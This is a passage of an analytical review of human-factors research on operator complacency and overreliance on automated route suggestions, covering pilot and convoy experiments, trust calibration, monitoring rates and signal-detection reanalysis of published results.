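In Case 3, the researchers deliberately included a poor suggestion. Thunderstorms lay along the route from Cheyenne to San Antonio, and some rose well above the aircraft's maximum altitude. The computer treated the weather forecast as certain, so it suggested passing to the east, between two severe storms that might merge. A route to the west was safer. The table shows how many of the ten pilots in each group chose the eastern route, either by accepting the computer's plan or on their own.

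| Choice | Sketching only | Suggestions on request | Automatic suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: the computer's exact route, a reasonable one | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Case 2: north of the storm, the more efficient direction | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Case 3: the poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Case 4: north of the storm, one of two reasonable directions | 5 | 5 | 7 |

In Case 3, one of the ten pilots who received no computer suggestions chose the poor route, compared with four of the ten to whom the computer suggested it automatically. One would expect this if the suggestion drew pilots towards a bad plan, but with such small groups, a gap of three pilots could easily be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.30). The three pilots in the middle group are harder to interpret, because the computer offered the eastern route only if a pilot asked it to avoid all turbulence and rain. If the pilot allowed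 light turbulence and rain, it offered the western one.

The evidence from Case 1 is much stronger. All 30 pilots went north of the storm. Of the 20 who could get suggestions from the computer, 18 chose its route, while six of the ten who sketched their own stayed further from the storm. The difference between the groups was statistically significant. The suggestions therefore influenced the pilots' choices, but since all of these routes were reasonable, the result doesn't show that the suggestions made those choices worse.

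Layton and colleagues traced this difference to the point where pilots who sketched a route had to choose where to go after passing north of the storm. These pilots zoomed in on the map and saw that the shorter path ran close to the storm's forecast position, which led them to consider what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most pilots with a suggested route viewed the whole route on a national map, saw that it avoided the storm and accepted it. The researchers had also overlooked this risk when they designed the case, and had not predicted that the sketching group would choose a more cautious route.

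In Case 1, none of the 20 pilots with access to suggestions worked out detailed routes both north and south of the storm, whereas four of the ten in the sketching group did. This is consistent with a narrower search. In Case 3, however, nine of the ten pilots with automatic suggestions explored more than one direction in detail, compared with five in the sketching group and three in the group with suggestions on request. At least one of the pilots who accepted the bad route must therefore have considered an alternative.

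One pilot with automatic suggestions compared the eastern route with the original and then sketched a route to the west. He rejected the western route because the forecast showed moderate turbulence on the last third of the flight, and went back to the computer's suggestion. Afterwards he said he would prefer the western route. Several others similarly rejected an alternative because of one drawback, without examining the computer's plan as critically, and then accepted that plan by default.

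Layton and colleagues call "overreliance" a shallow label because it doesn't explain how pilots came to give the computer too much weight or what a designer could do about it. Sketching routes did not guarantee a good decision. One pilot in the sketching group chose the poor eastern route without any suggestion from the computer, after deciding on one section at a time and never comparing the complete routes.

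Suggestions also had clear benefits. In Case 2, four pilots in the sketching group flew south into headwinds, which used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer than a northern route would have. Three pilots in that group had not looked at the wind map. In Case 3, one pilot sketched a route around the whole storm that used 24% more fuel than the sensible western route. Removing suggestions would prevent some errors but allow others.

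Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, extended the work to airline dispatchers, who plan and monitor flights from the ground. Using data from 30 pilots and 27 dispatchers, they found that seeing the software's suggestion early in their own evaluation could change how people assessed the situation and compared alternatives. Having a person make the final decision is a weaker safeguard if the software has already influenced their understanding of the problem.

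Even so, professionals don't always accept what a computer proposes. Aerospace America reported that dispatchers at Alaska Airlines accepted 32% of the suggestions from Flyways, an AI route-planning tool, during a six-month trial that began in mid-2020. That figure alone doesn't show whether they made good decisions, because they may have rejected good suggestions or accepted bad ones.

Convoy operators have fewer options than the pilots did, since they can only take the detour or stay on the original road. RoboLeader's suggestion therefore can't narrow their search much, but it could still lead them to check only whether anything is wrong with the detour, and not whether the original road is clear. They could then approve a safe detour around a roadblock that no longer exists.

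### What the experiments can separate

The flight experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of a suggestion. Missing data can't explain the difference between the groups, because all the pilots could look at the same weather displays. Competing duties are also a poor explanation, because planning the route was their only task.

Trust is harder to rule out because the poor suggestion came third for everyone. By then, pilots in the automatic group had seen the computer suggest good routes in Cases 1 and 2, while those in the sketching group had seen none. The automatic group may have accepted the eastern route because the suggestion shaped their thinking, because the computer had been right before, or both. Presenting the poor suggestion first to half the pilots would have helped distinguish these explanations.

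Deference could also explain why a pilot accepted the reroute in Case 3, because the forecast was uncertain and the pilot might have thought that the computer understood the weather better. The pilot who later said he preferred the western route did not defend the computer's judgement, which gives some reason to doubt that he deferred to it. However, people's views after a decision are not a reliable record of what they thought at the time.

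The 2013 convoy experiment can separate the effects of route suggestions from those of automatic spacing only for workload, attention and target detection. The four-robot experiment can separate the effects of false alarms from those of misses at the same level of reliability, but changes in trust and in the amount of scanning would both affect the results.

A fuller test would give operators the same wrong detour after either two or twenty correct suggestions, with and without a simultaneous camera search. Some operators would also record their own choice of route before seeing the agent's. If only the number of earlier correct suggestions mattered, trust would be the likely cause. A difference that appeared only during the camera search would point to attention. If choosing a route first removed most of the errors, the suggestion was probably shaping operators' judgement, but telling this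 apart from deference would require a further comparison of cases with clear and ambiguous evidence.

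## Signs of complacency in decision times, eye movements and ratings

Besides route decisions, Wright and colleagues recorded how long operators took to decide, how their eyes moved, how they answered command's questions and how many threats they found. Afterwards, operators rated their workload and the agent. These measures might help separate operators who didn't check from those who checked and got it wrong.

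Each experiment compared three conditions: a suggestion alone (no-reason), a suggestion with its reason (reason), and a suggestion with its reason and the age of the information (reason-plus-age). In the first experiment, operators accepted an average of 3.25, 1.14 and 2.65 of the six wrong suggestions, respectively. In the second, where the map also showed hazards on the detour, the averages were lower and did not differ significantly between conditions. If complacency explains the differences in the first experiment, it should also have affected decision times, eye movements and ratings.

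### Decision time

An operator who accepts a suggestion without checking it is likely to decide quickly. Wright and colleagues expected people to take longer when the display gave them more to consider, so they treated unusually short decision times as a possible sign of complacency. But a decision can also be quick because it seems easy. If the map shows a roadblock and RoboLeader gives that roadblock as the reason for its suggestion, the operator may see nothing left to check. A slow decision can reflect careful thought, confusion, or a message that arrived at a busy moment.

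The report defines decision time as the time from the agent's alert to the operator's choice, so it includes both the wait for an acknowledgement, while the convoy was still moving, and the pause that followed. Everyone acknowledged within the 15 seconds. Competing tasks could delay the acknowledgement, and they could explain why an operator had earlier missed or forgotten the decisive message. They are a poor explanation for a hasty choice during the pause, because the operator could then look back at command's messages without neglecting the cameras.

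Some of the published times conflict. For wrong suggestions in the first experiment, one table gives overall averages of 3.82, 2.96 and 3.41 seconds, but its averages for correct rejections and incorrect acceptances all exceed six seconds. An overall average should fall between the averages of its parts. A later table gives 7.63, 7.20 and 7.89 seconds, which are much more plausible.

The shorter times may cover only the period when the simulation was paused. *The Effect of Agent Reasoning Transparency on Automation Bias*, a 2016 chapter on the first experiment, measures decision times from the acknowledgement and gives similar averages of 3.5, 2.8 and 3.2 seconds for all decisions. If so, at least half of the total decision time passed before the simulation paused, and the longer times would include how long people took to notice and acknowledge a message as well as how long they thought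 about it.

The table below shows the average times, in seconds, for wrong suggestions. The numbers in brackets refer to people who accepted at least one wrong suggestion.

| Condition | Experiment 1: correct rejection | Experiment 1: incorrect acceptance | Experiment 2: correct rejection | Experiment 2: incorrect acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reason | 7.47 | 8.04 (18) | 10.84 | 12.17 (11) |
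| Reason | 7.49 | 6.09 (11) | 11.25 | 14.37 (12) |
| Reason plus age | 8.14 | 7.90 (14) | 12.52 | 12.39 (12) |

In the reason condition, incorrect acceptances took 6.09 seconds in the first experiment and 14.37 seconds in the second. The faster acceptances in the first experiment look more like complacency. People there who saw a reason made this error significantly faster than people who saw none, although they had slightly more to read. Wright and colleagues suggest that they may have deliberated less.

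But the reason condition also had the fewest incorrect acceptances, so the number of errors and their speed suggest that different groups were complacent. We can't tell why from the decision times alone. Perhaps the reasons helped the people who were checking, so most of the remaining errors were hasty, or perhaps a reason that matched the map made a wrong detour look obviously right.

The slow errors in the second experiment are harder to attribute to a lack of checking. Operators had longer messages and more map icons to read, which slowed their correct rejections in the reason condition by about 3.8 seconds. Their incorrect acceptances slowed by about 8.3 seconds, so the extra reading probably accounts for less than half of that increase. Wright and colleagues think these were mostly errors of judgement. That seems right, but the evidence is thin, because the 12 people in the second experiment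 who made both kinds of response were not significantly slower when they were wrong (p = .146).

Other conclusions about complacency depend on which table one uses. In the reason-plus-age condition of the second experiment, incorrect acceptances took about as long as correct rejections. Wright and colleagues interpret this as a possible sign that overworked operators had stopped engaging with the task. However, their later comparison of the two experiments lists the same incorrect acceptances at 15.70 seconds instead of 12.39, which makes these errors look slow as well. The standard deviation is also much larger, at 11.23 seconds instead of 4.60, so a few very slow responses may account for the discrepancy.

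The researchers also suggest that the extra map information may have encouraged complacency in the no-reason condition, because decision times there did not rise significantly between experiments. This holds only when correct and incorrect responses are analyzed separately. When they are combined, decision times for wrong suggestions rose significantly, from 7.63 to 11.14 seconds.

Decision times on suggestions that operators should have accepted raise a similar problem. In the first experiment, people in the reason condition took significantly longer over incorrect rejections than over correct acceptances. Wright and colleagues found no significant difference in the other two conditions and thought this might show a more complacent attitude. But only seven people in one of those conditions and six in the other made an incorrect rejection, and the gaps were similar in all three conditions: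 2.6 seconds with no reason, 2.2 with a reason and 1.6 with a reason and its age. The lack of a significant difference could easily result from having so few errors to analyse.

Across all decisions, errors took slightly longer than correct responses in the first experiment and clearly longer in the second. If most errors came from approving suggestions without thinking, they should have been faster than correct responses.

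### Eye movements and pupil size

An infrared eye tracker recorded operators' gaze 120 times a second. Wright and colleagues calculated three measures of mental workload from the recordings: the number of fixations, their average duration and pupil diameter.

Complacency doesn't have a clear effect on any of these measures. An operator who has stopped checking the route might make fewer fixations, or just as many but on the camera pictures. Long fixations can mean deep thought or a difficult search, but studies of vigilance also link them to daydreaming. Pupils can widen from interest instead of mental effort, and they also respond to light. Boredom and tiredness are realistic alternative explanations, because the researchers dismissed three people who fell asleep during the first experiment and two who did during the second.

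The next table gives group averages for the eye measures and the measures discussed below. Where the report gives two values for an average, the table uses the one from the report's comparison of the experiments.

| Measure | Exp. 1: no reason | Exp. 1: reason | Exp. 1: reason plus age | Exp. 2: no reason | Exp. 2: reason | Exp. 2: reason plus age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixations per mission | 4,831 | 5,110 | 4,897 | 4,864 | 4,950 | 4,995 |
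| Fixation duration (ms) | 261 | 277 | 267 | 279 | 264 | 272 |
| Pupil diameter (mm) | 3.74 | 3.62 | 3.51 | 3.77 | 3.43 | 3.48 |
| Perceived workload (0–100) | 64.7 | 65.2 | 60.7 | 67.0 | 62.8 | 61.5 |
| Awareness: scenery | 1.4 | 0.1 | 3.9 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Awareness: reason for route | 10.9 | 12.6 | 11.3 | 14.8 | 13.2 | 15.2 |
| Awareness: future safety | 1.9 | 3.4 | 8.1 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
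| Threats detected | 44.5 | 45.1 | 44.8 | 45.3 | 47.7 | 40.3 |
| False alarms | 20.8 | 16.4 | 15.3 | 16.3 | 16.7 | 15.9 |
| Trust rating (12–84) | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 | 51.0 | 51.8 | 52.0 |

In one of the original tables for the second experiment, the labels for fixation count and duration appear to be swapped. As labelled, the table would mean that operators made about 270 fixations in half an hour, each lasting almost five seconds. The later comparison gives the same numbers with the labels reversed, which is more plausible.

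The sample is a bigger problem, because the main analysis of the first experiment includes eye data from only 12 people in each condition, while the later comparison includes 19 or 20. People in the reason condition made the fewest fixations in the smaller sample (4,810) but the most in the larger one (5,110). The conditions did not differ significantly in either analysis, so there is little reason to think the order reflects a real effect.

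Fixation duration was also inconsistent between experiments. In the first experiment, fixations were slightly longer in the reason condition, which Wright and colleagues thought might reflect greater engagement. In the second, the same condition had the shortest fixations.

Pupil size is slightly more informative. In the second experiment, pupils were significantly larger in the no-reason condition than in the other two combined, although the overall test across all three was not significant. The first experiment showed a similar but non-significant pattern. If larger pupils reflect mental effort, operators without reasons were working harder, though they could still have been neglecting the route while concentrating on something else.

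A more basic limitation is that these figures are averages over whole missions. Suppose that reading "Crowd dispersed All Clear Sector C9" takes about six fixations, one per word. Each mission had two such decisive messages, so reading both would take about 12 fixations out of nearly 5,000. If one operator read both messages and another read neither, the difference would be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation between people, whose totals typically differed by several hundred. The averages also don't show where anyone was looking, so an operator could have a normal fixation count without ever looking at command's messages.

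### Workload

Both high and low workload ratings can be consistent with complacency. Complacent operators may report a low workload because checking less is less work. But a heavy workload can also cause people to check less, and someone who neglects the route to concentrate on the cameras may feel as busy as before.

Wright and colleagues suggest that high workload may explain the incorrect acceptances in the no-reason condition of the first experiment. In the reason-plus-age condition, they take lower ratings of time pressure as a possible sign that operators were "out of the loop", or no longer involved enough to follow what the system was doing. Either explanation could be correct, but the ratings are weak evidence for them if opposite results lead to a similar conclusion.

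Operators rated their workload once, after all three missions, using the NASA-TLX questionnaire. Overall ratings did not differ significantly between conditions in either experiment. In the first experiment, ratings of time pressure fell from 61.75 in the reason condition to 45.75 in the reason-plus-age condition, and ratings of frustration fell from 48.50 to 34.00. Both drops were large, but the differences across conditions did not meet the stricter significance threshold that the researchers set because they were testing six scales.

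Wright, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency's Effect on Operator Workload*, found that the questionnaire and the physiological measures disagreed. They concluded that the ambiguous information in the most detailed display increased effort and led to more complacent behaviour. The effort ratings in the full report on the first experiment give little support for the claim about effort. They averaged 71.25 with a reason, 72.25 with a reason and its age, and 76.25 with no reason.

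### Situation awareness and threat detection

If operators neglect the route to concentrate on their other tasks, they should do worse on questions about the route and better, or at least no worse, on questions about the scenery. They should also find more threats.

Part of this pattern appeared in the first experiment. People in the reason-plus-age condition accepted more wrong detours than those in the reason condition, but scored significantly higher on questions about the scenery. Wright and colleagues think these participants probably paid more attention to their surroundings at the expense of other duties.

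The answers to the other questions fit less well with complacency. Scores for understanding the reason for the current route did not differ significantly between conditions. Scores for predicting the convoy's safety tended to rise as the display gave more information, which one wouldn't expect if operators had lost track of the route. Both kinds of question came after the choice of route, so the answers may reflect the choice itself and can't show what the operator knew beforehand.

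Understanding of the route seemed to improve between the experiments, significantly in the no-reason and reason-plus-age conditions. More information on the map may have helped operators follow what was happening. But the highest individual score also rose, from 18 to 25, which suggests more points were available in the second experiment. With more hazards to identify, a higher score would not necessarily mean better understanding.

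The camera search is another test of whether attention had moved away from the route. In the first experiment, people found about 45 threats in every condition, even though those in the no-reason condition accepted almost three times as many wrong detours as those in the reason condition. Neglecting the route doesn't seem to have helped their search. People in the no-reason condition also clicked on significantly more harmless figures, an average of 20.8 compared with 16.4 in the reason condition. They may have searched more hurriedly or been more willing to report a doubtful figure.

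In the second experiment, people in the reason-plus-age condition found the fewest threats, 40.3 compared with 47.7 in the reason condition, a borderline difference (p = .052). They also accepted slightly more wrong detours, but this difference was not significant. If these differences are real, the extra information made both tasks harder, and the operators were not neglecting one task to do better on the other.

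Complacency is still possible, because an operator may check the route less without using the spare time well, and looking at the cameras longer doesn't guarantee finding more threats. But the results don't show the clear trade-off between tasks that would make neglect of the route the best explanation.

### Trust ratings

In the first experiment, trust in RoboLeader was lowest in the reason condition, which also had the fewest incorrect acceptances. Trust ratings averaged 54.4 in that condition, 58.6 with no reason and 61.6 with a reason and its age. Only the difference between the reason and reason-plus-age conditions was significant. Wright and colleagues suggest that people who saw a plain reason were more critical of the agent's recommendations and therefore made fewer errors.

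The ratings could also be a consequence of the decisions. Operators filled in the survey only after finishing all three missions, so those who had caught RoboLeader making mistakes had reason to trust it less, and those who had missed them had reason to think it had done well. Low trust may have led people to check more, checking may have lowered their trust, or both. Asking for a rating before the missions and again after each one would help show which came first.

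Ratings of the agent's usability followed a similar pattern and were significantly lower in the reason condition than in either of the others. The lower ratings may reflect less reliance on the agent rather than a dislike of seeing reasons, because the usability questions cover whether operators used its recommendations and include the statement "I relied heavily on the RoboLeader for the task". Operators who correctly rejected more suggestions might give lower answers to these questions without finding the display harder to use.

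Average trust in the second experiment was between 51 and 52 in all three conditions. In the no-reason and reason-plus-age conditions, it was significantly lower than in the first experiment. With hazards visible on the suggested route, operators had more reasons to question the agent, which may have lowered their ratings. The ratings don't measure whether operators checked its individual suggestions more carefully.

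### The separate analysis of eye movements

In another analysis, *The Effect of Agent Reasoning Transparency on Complacent Behavior*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) came closer to observing what operators checked. They examined the setting with limited route information, as in the first experiment, to find out whether incorrect acceptances came from complacency or from difficulty in processing information. They divided the screen into areas of interest so that they could analyse where people looked as well as how their eyes moved in general.

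They concluded that operators accepted incorrect recommendations for different reasons in different conditions. When the agent gave no reason for its recommendation, operators were probably complacent. When it gave a reason and the reason's age, they were more likely overwhelmed by the amount or type of information and struggled to use it in their decision. This is an important change from treating every incorrect acceptance as complacent behaviour.

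The diagnosis of complacency is plausible for the no-reason condition, since operators had both the evidence and the time to consider it. But a group's gaze pattern shows at most what its members tended to do, not that everyone who accepted a particular detour had failed to check it.

"Overwhelmed" may be too strong for the reason-plus-age condition. The only extra information in the first experiment was the number of hours since the agent had received its report. Operators given this number reported less time pressure and frustration than those in the reason condition and found just as many threats. The type of information is a more convincing explanation than the amount. Wright and colleagues acknowledge in the full report that they told operators what the number meant but not how to use it. An operator could be unsure whether a four-hour-old report was still reliable without feeling overworked.

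*Gaze-informed signatures of trust and collaboration in human-autonomy teams*, a 2025 article, presents how often people look back at an automated agent as a measure of how closely they monitor its performance. People looked back more often in complex environments and less often when the agent was more versatile. Looking less at a more capable agent may be sensible, so a low count needs a standard for comparison before it can indicate complacency.

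### A record that would identify complacency

To identify complacency in a particular decision, a researcher would need to know which sources the operator consulted before choosing, when, and for how long. In the convoy task all the windows were visible at once, so the researcher would have to infer this from gaze. Another version of the task could keep each message closed until the operator clicked on it. That would give a clearer record, but the extra click might discourage people from checking.

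The record should also include what else was happening. Suppose that command has reported a road clear and RoboLeader still suggests a detour, which the operator accepts. The following hypothetical records would all count as one incorrect acceptance:

| Looks at command's message | Other demands | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| None before the decision | Nothing urgent, and the message was still visible during the pause | Complacency |
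| None before the decision | Several threats at once, and the message had gone by the time of the pause | Too much work |
| One glance, too short to read the text | Nothing urgent | Insufficient checking |
| Three seconds when it arrived, none later | A question from command just before the suggestion | Forgetting |
| Three seconds during the pause | None | Misunderstanding, or deference to the agent |
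| First look after accepting | Nothing urgent | Checking too late |

The duration of a look helps rule out some explanations, but as with Brook, it can't show that the operator understood the information. An operator might also see a short message in their peripheral vision. The last two rows would look almost identical in a mission average, even though only one operator had the evidence before choosing.

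A useful record would cover correct suggestions as well as wrong ones. Operators don't know in advance which suggestions are wrong, so a habit of not checking should appear in both. In the convoy task, researchers could then examine 18 decisions per person instead of six. They could also see whether checking declined over time, as Parasuraman and Manzey's model predicts. If an operator looked at command's messages less with each mission, while the messages stayed just as important and the other tasks just as demanding, that would be good evidence of complacency even if the operator never accepted a wrong detour.

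## How appropriate reliance differs from complacency

A record of where operators looked can show how much they checked, but we need a standard of appropriate reliance to judge whether that was the right amount. An operator who reads half of command's messages may be neglecting the route or sensibly dividing their attention among several jobs. Reliance is appropriate when operators check and accept advice to the degree justified by its reliability, the evidence at hand, the consequences of error and the effort of checking.

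### Trust that matches the agent's ability

Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on trust in people and machines, gives the best-known account of appropriate reliance. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour. Trust is roughly the expectation that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. It guides reliance but doesn't fully determine it, because someone may trust a system and still not use it if switching it on takes too long.

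Inappropriate reliance takes two forms, misuse and disuse. Misuse means relying on automation when it can't do the job adequately. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did this when their navigation system malfunctioned and they let the ship drift off course for 24 hours, until it ran aground. Disuse means rejecting automation that would have helped, as some paper mill operators did with automated controllers. In the convoy task, an incorrect acceptance looks like misuse and an incorrect rejection looks like disuse.

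Lee and See describe three ways in which trust can match or fail to match what a system can do:

- **Calibration** is how well the level of trust corresponds to the system's ability. Overtrust exceeds that ability, and distrust falls short of it.
- **Resolution** is how much trust changes when ability changes. Someone who trusts a 60% reliable agent almost as much as a 90% reliable one has poor resolution.
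- **Specificity** is whether trust applies to a particular function or moment, or only to the system as a whole over a long period.

Good calibration to an agent's average reliability helps only if the operator can also tell when the agent is likely to be wrong. Suppose an operator knows that RoboLeader is right two times in three, and therefore accepts two thirds of its suggestions, chosen at random. On average, this operator would accept eight of the 12 right suggestions and reject two of the six wrong ones, making 10 correct decisions out of 18. Accepting every suggestion would result in 12 correct decisions.

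Appropriate reliance takes some understanding of how the agent works. Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information that trust can rest on: how well the automation has performed, the process it uses, and the purpose its designers had in mind. For RoboLeader, information about the process is the most useful. An operator who knows that RoboLeader plans from a map of reported hazards has good reason to trust it less just after command reports that a hazard has gone, and to trust it as before at the next decision.

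### How often an operator should check

In 2000, the human factors researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that monitoring is complacent only if it falls below an optimal rate. Researchers therefore have to work out how often a person should look at each source before they can call anyone complacent. Missed failures don't prove complacency, because even an ideal monitor can look at only one place at a time and will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a failure occurs.

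In the early meter-monitoring experiment, for example, participants had ten seconds to notice a failure. Suppose that, given their other two tasks, the best schedule was to glance at the meters every 15 seconds. If failures began at random moments, someone who followed this schedule perfectly would miss a third of them on average without being complacent. Someone who looked every 30 seconds would be complacent, but would make no errors while the automation happened to work.

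Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) tried to calculate such a standard in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. They modelled a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated, and assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention. In the model, the best strategy did not depend on how reliable the automation was. When they applied the model to data from earlier experiments, they found that people whose automation was constantly and highly reliable had monitored less efficiently than the best strategy, but became more efficient over time. Bagheri and Jamieson consider this inconsistent with complacency.

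The improvement counts against Parasuraman and Manzey's feedback loop, which predicts that success gradually makes people check less. It doesn't rule out complacency, since people could have checked too little at first and then corrected themselves. The model's recommendation is also surprising, because one would expect a less reliable system to need checking more often. Any such standard depends on how heavily the researchers weigh missing a failure against looking away from something else.

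### When accepting is the better choice

The same reasoning about costs applies to the decision itself. Let *p* be the probability that a suggestion is wrong, *A* the cost of an incorrect acceptance and *R* the cost of an incorrect rejection. If correct decisions cost nothing, accepting has an expected cost of *p* × *A*, because the operator pays *A* only when the suggestion is wrong. Rejecting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *R*. The operator should therefore accept when

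*p* × *A* < (1 − *p*) × *R*

or, equivalently, when *p* is less than *R* / (*A* + *R*).

Without any other evidence about the road ahead, the chance that a RoboLeader suggestion is wrong is one in three. The operator should therefore accept it unless a needless detour (*A*) is more than twice as bad as driving into a hazard (*R*).

Now suppose the operator reads that the crowd in sector C9 has dispersed, which raises the probability that the detour is wrong to 95%. If the two errors are equally bad, rejecting the detour is clearly better, with an expected loss of 0.05 against 0.95 for accepting it. But if driving into the hazard would be 20 times as bad as a needless detour, the expected loss is 1.00 for rejecting and 0.95 for accepting. An operator could therefore read the message, believe it and still have a good reason to accept the detour.

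Consequences this unequal are realistic in military work. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) describes trust as a judgement about whether benefits outweigh risk, and risk as a combination of likelihood and severity. The US military standard it reproduces classes an accident as catastrophic if it kills someone or costs at least $10 million, and as negligible if it causes no lost working day or costs less than $100,000. If hitting a roadside bomb is catastrophic and a short detour is negligible, the money thresholds alone imply a ratio of at least 100 to 1. An operator should then accept the detour unless they are more than 99% sure that it is unnecessary.

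The ratio would be very different for a traffic jam, where both errors mainly waste time. A detour can also be dangerous if nobody has scouted the road or if the convoy is carrying casualties. An operator may therefore be right to accept a doubtful detour around a suspected bomb but reject an equally doubtful one around a crowd.

### What a check is worth

The acceptance rule tests a choice against the evidence the operator has, so it can't show whether they should have gathered more. Someone who never reads command's messages still faces a one in three chance of error, and accepting may be their best option, even if they were complacent in not reading the messages.

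Let *K* be the loss from checking, such as a threat the operator misses while reading. If a check always revealed the truth, an operator who would otherwise accept should check whenever *K* is less than *p* × *A*, the expected loss from accepting without checking. In the convoy task, a check would be worthwhile if *K* were less than a third of the loss from a needless detour.

Real checks are imperfect, and they can lead an operator to reject good suggestions as well as bad ones. If an operator who checks rejects a share *s* of the wrong suggestions and a share *r* of the right ones, checking is worthwhile when

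*K* < (*p* × *s* × *A*) − ((1 − *p*) × *r* × *R*)

In the reason condition of the first experiment, people rejected about 81% of wrong suggestions, but also about 9% of right ones. Compared with accepting everything, this reduced the harm from needless detours by about 0.27 × *A* per decision and increased the harm from hazards by about 0.06 × *R*. If driving into a hazard is more than about 4.4 times as bad as a needless detour, the group as a whole would have done better to accept every suggestion without reading it.

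Checking can still be worthwhile when hazards are serious. An operator who knew the consequences of errors could check and then reject only on overwhelming evidence, which would reduce *r*. But checking more leads to better decisions only if operators also take those consequences into account when they act on what they find.

Checking took little time in the convoy task. A message arrived about every 30 seconds, or roughly 60 times in a half-hour mission. If each took two seconds to read, reading them all would have taken about two minutes. Looking back during the pause took almost no effort if the relevant message was still there. The best defence for skipping that check would be that the answer didn't matter, because a needless detour did no harm.

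### Discrimination and acceptance bias

An operator can avoid accepting wrong suggestions by learning to recognise them or by rejecting more suggestions overall. Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse decisions under uncertainty, separates the two. It assumes that the operator has an impression of how likely each suggestion is to be right, and accepts the suggestion if that likelihood exceeds a personal cut-off. Right suggestions tend to seem more likely to be right than wrong ones do, but the impressions overlap.

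**Discrimination (d′)** is the distance between the average impressions of right and wrong suggestions, in standard deviations. Zero means that the operator can't tell them apart. **Acceptance bias (c)** is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between those averages. Negative values mean a leaning towards accepting. If *H* is the share of right suggestions the operator accepts and *F* is the share of wrong ones, then

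d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

c = −½ × [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

where z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1.

Wright and colleagues calculated d′ for the camera search but not for the route decisions. The values below are new calculations from their published averages, not results that they reported. For the no-reason condition of the first experiment, the steps are:

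1. Operators incorrectly rejected an average of 0.85 of the 12 right suggestions, or 7.1%. They therefore accepted 92.9%, which is *H*.
2. They incorrectly accepted 3.25 of the six wrong suggestions, so *F* is 54.2%.
3. On the bell curve, z(92.9%) is 1.47 and z(54.2%) is 0.10.
4. Subtracting gives a d′ of 1.37. Adding the two, halving the sum and changing its sign gives a c of −0.79.

| Condition | Incorrect acceptances (of 6) | Incorrect rejections (of 12) | *H* | *F* | d′ | c |
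|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exp. 1: no reason | 3.25 | 0.85 | 92.9% | 54.2% | 1.4 | −0.8 |
| Exp. 1: reason | 1.14 | 1.10 | 90.8% | 19.0% | 2.2 | −0.2 |
| Exp. 1: reason plus age | 2.65 | 0.75 | 93.8% | 44.2% | 1.7 | −0.7 |
| Exp. 2: no reason | 1.00 | 3.75 | 68.8% | 16.7% | 1.5 | +0.2 |
| Exp. 2: reason | 0.90 | 3.80 | 68.3% | 15.0% | 1.5 | +0.3 |
| Exp. 2: reason plus age | 1.50 | 3.10 | 74.2% | 25.0% | 1.3 | 0.0 |

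Operators who were given no reasons seem far less complacent in the second experiment, where the map also showed hazards on the detour, if judged only by incorrect acceptances, but they avoided bad detours mainly by rejecting more detours of every kind. Their bias went from strongly favouring acceptance to slightly favouring rejection, while their discrimination between good and bad detours hardly changed, from about 1.4 to 1.5.

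Wright and colleagues acknowledge that the low number of incorrect acceptances in the second experiment is not very informative on its own, because the map gave people more reasons to reject a detour than to accept it. They cite a 1993 study by the psychologist Eldar Shafir, which found that people asked to reject an option concentrate on its drawbacks. Operators saw one piece of information about the original route and two about the detour, so they could find more faults with the detour.

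In the first experiment, showing a reason raised operators' discrimination from 1.4 to 2.2 and mostly removed their leaning towards accepting suggestions. The reason may have helped them connect the suggestion with the relevant message from command. It can't have revealed RoboLeader's mistakes by itself, because RoboLeader gave the same kind of reason whether it was right or wrong.

Less checking would normally reduce d′, because an operator who hasn't seen the decisive message can't use it to tell suggestions apart. Confusion would reduce d′ too, so a low value doesn't prove complacency. Nor does a negative c, because the best value is usually not zero. Under the theory's standard assumptions, the best cut-off is

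c = ln[(*p* × *A*) / ((1 − *p*) × *R*)] / d′

The fraction inside the logarithm compares the two sides of the acceptance rule. When they are equal, the logarithm is zero and the operator should have no bias. In the convoy task, if both errors are equally bad, the best c for someone with a d′ of 1.37 is about −0.5, because most suggestions are right. If driving into a hazard is 1.5 times as bad as a needless detour, the best value is about −0.8, which matches the no-reason group. If it is five times as bad, the best value is about −1.7, and the group that looks most complacent was too reluctant to accept suggestions.

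### What the averages hide

These calculations treat each group as one typical person, but operators in the no-reason condition of the first experiment varied too much for any one of them to be typical. Six of the 20 accepted all six wrong suggestions, while two accepted none. The group averaged 3.25 incorrect acceptances per operator, or 65 in total. The six who accepted every wrong suggestion made 36 of these, and the other 14 made 29, or about two each.

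If the six also accepted every right suggestion, they would have shown no ability to tell right suggestions from wrong ones, and the other 14 would have made all the incorrect rejections. Those 14 would have a d′ of about 1.7 and a c of about −0.4, which is close to the best bias when both kinds of error are equally serious. The group's average would then combine six people who didn't distinguish between suggestions with 14 who did so reasonably well. The published averages don't show whether this happened.

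Calculating d′ for each person and then averaging would be better, but z is infinite when *H* is 100%, as it was for the 33 of 60 participants in the first experiment who made no incorrect rejections. Researchers usually add a small correction to each count to avoid this. With only six wrong suggestions per person, however, the correction could noticeably change the result.

The estimates are also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for incorrect acceptances in the no-reason condition runs from 2.19 to 4.31. With everything else unchanged, the two ends of that interval give a d′ of 1.8 and 0.9, so the difference between 1.4 and 1.5 in the two experiments means very little. The change in bias is more convincing, because the same two ends give a c of −0.6 and −1.0, both well below the +0.2 of the second experiment.

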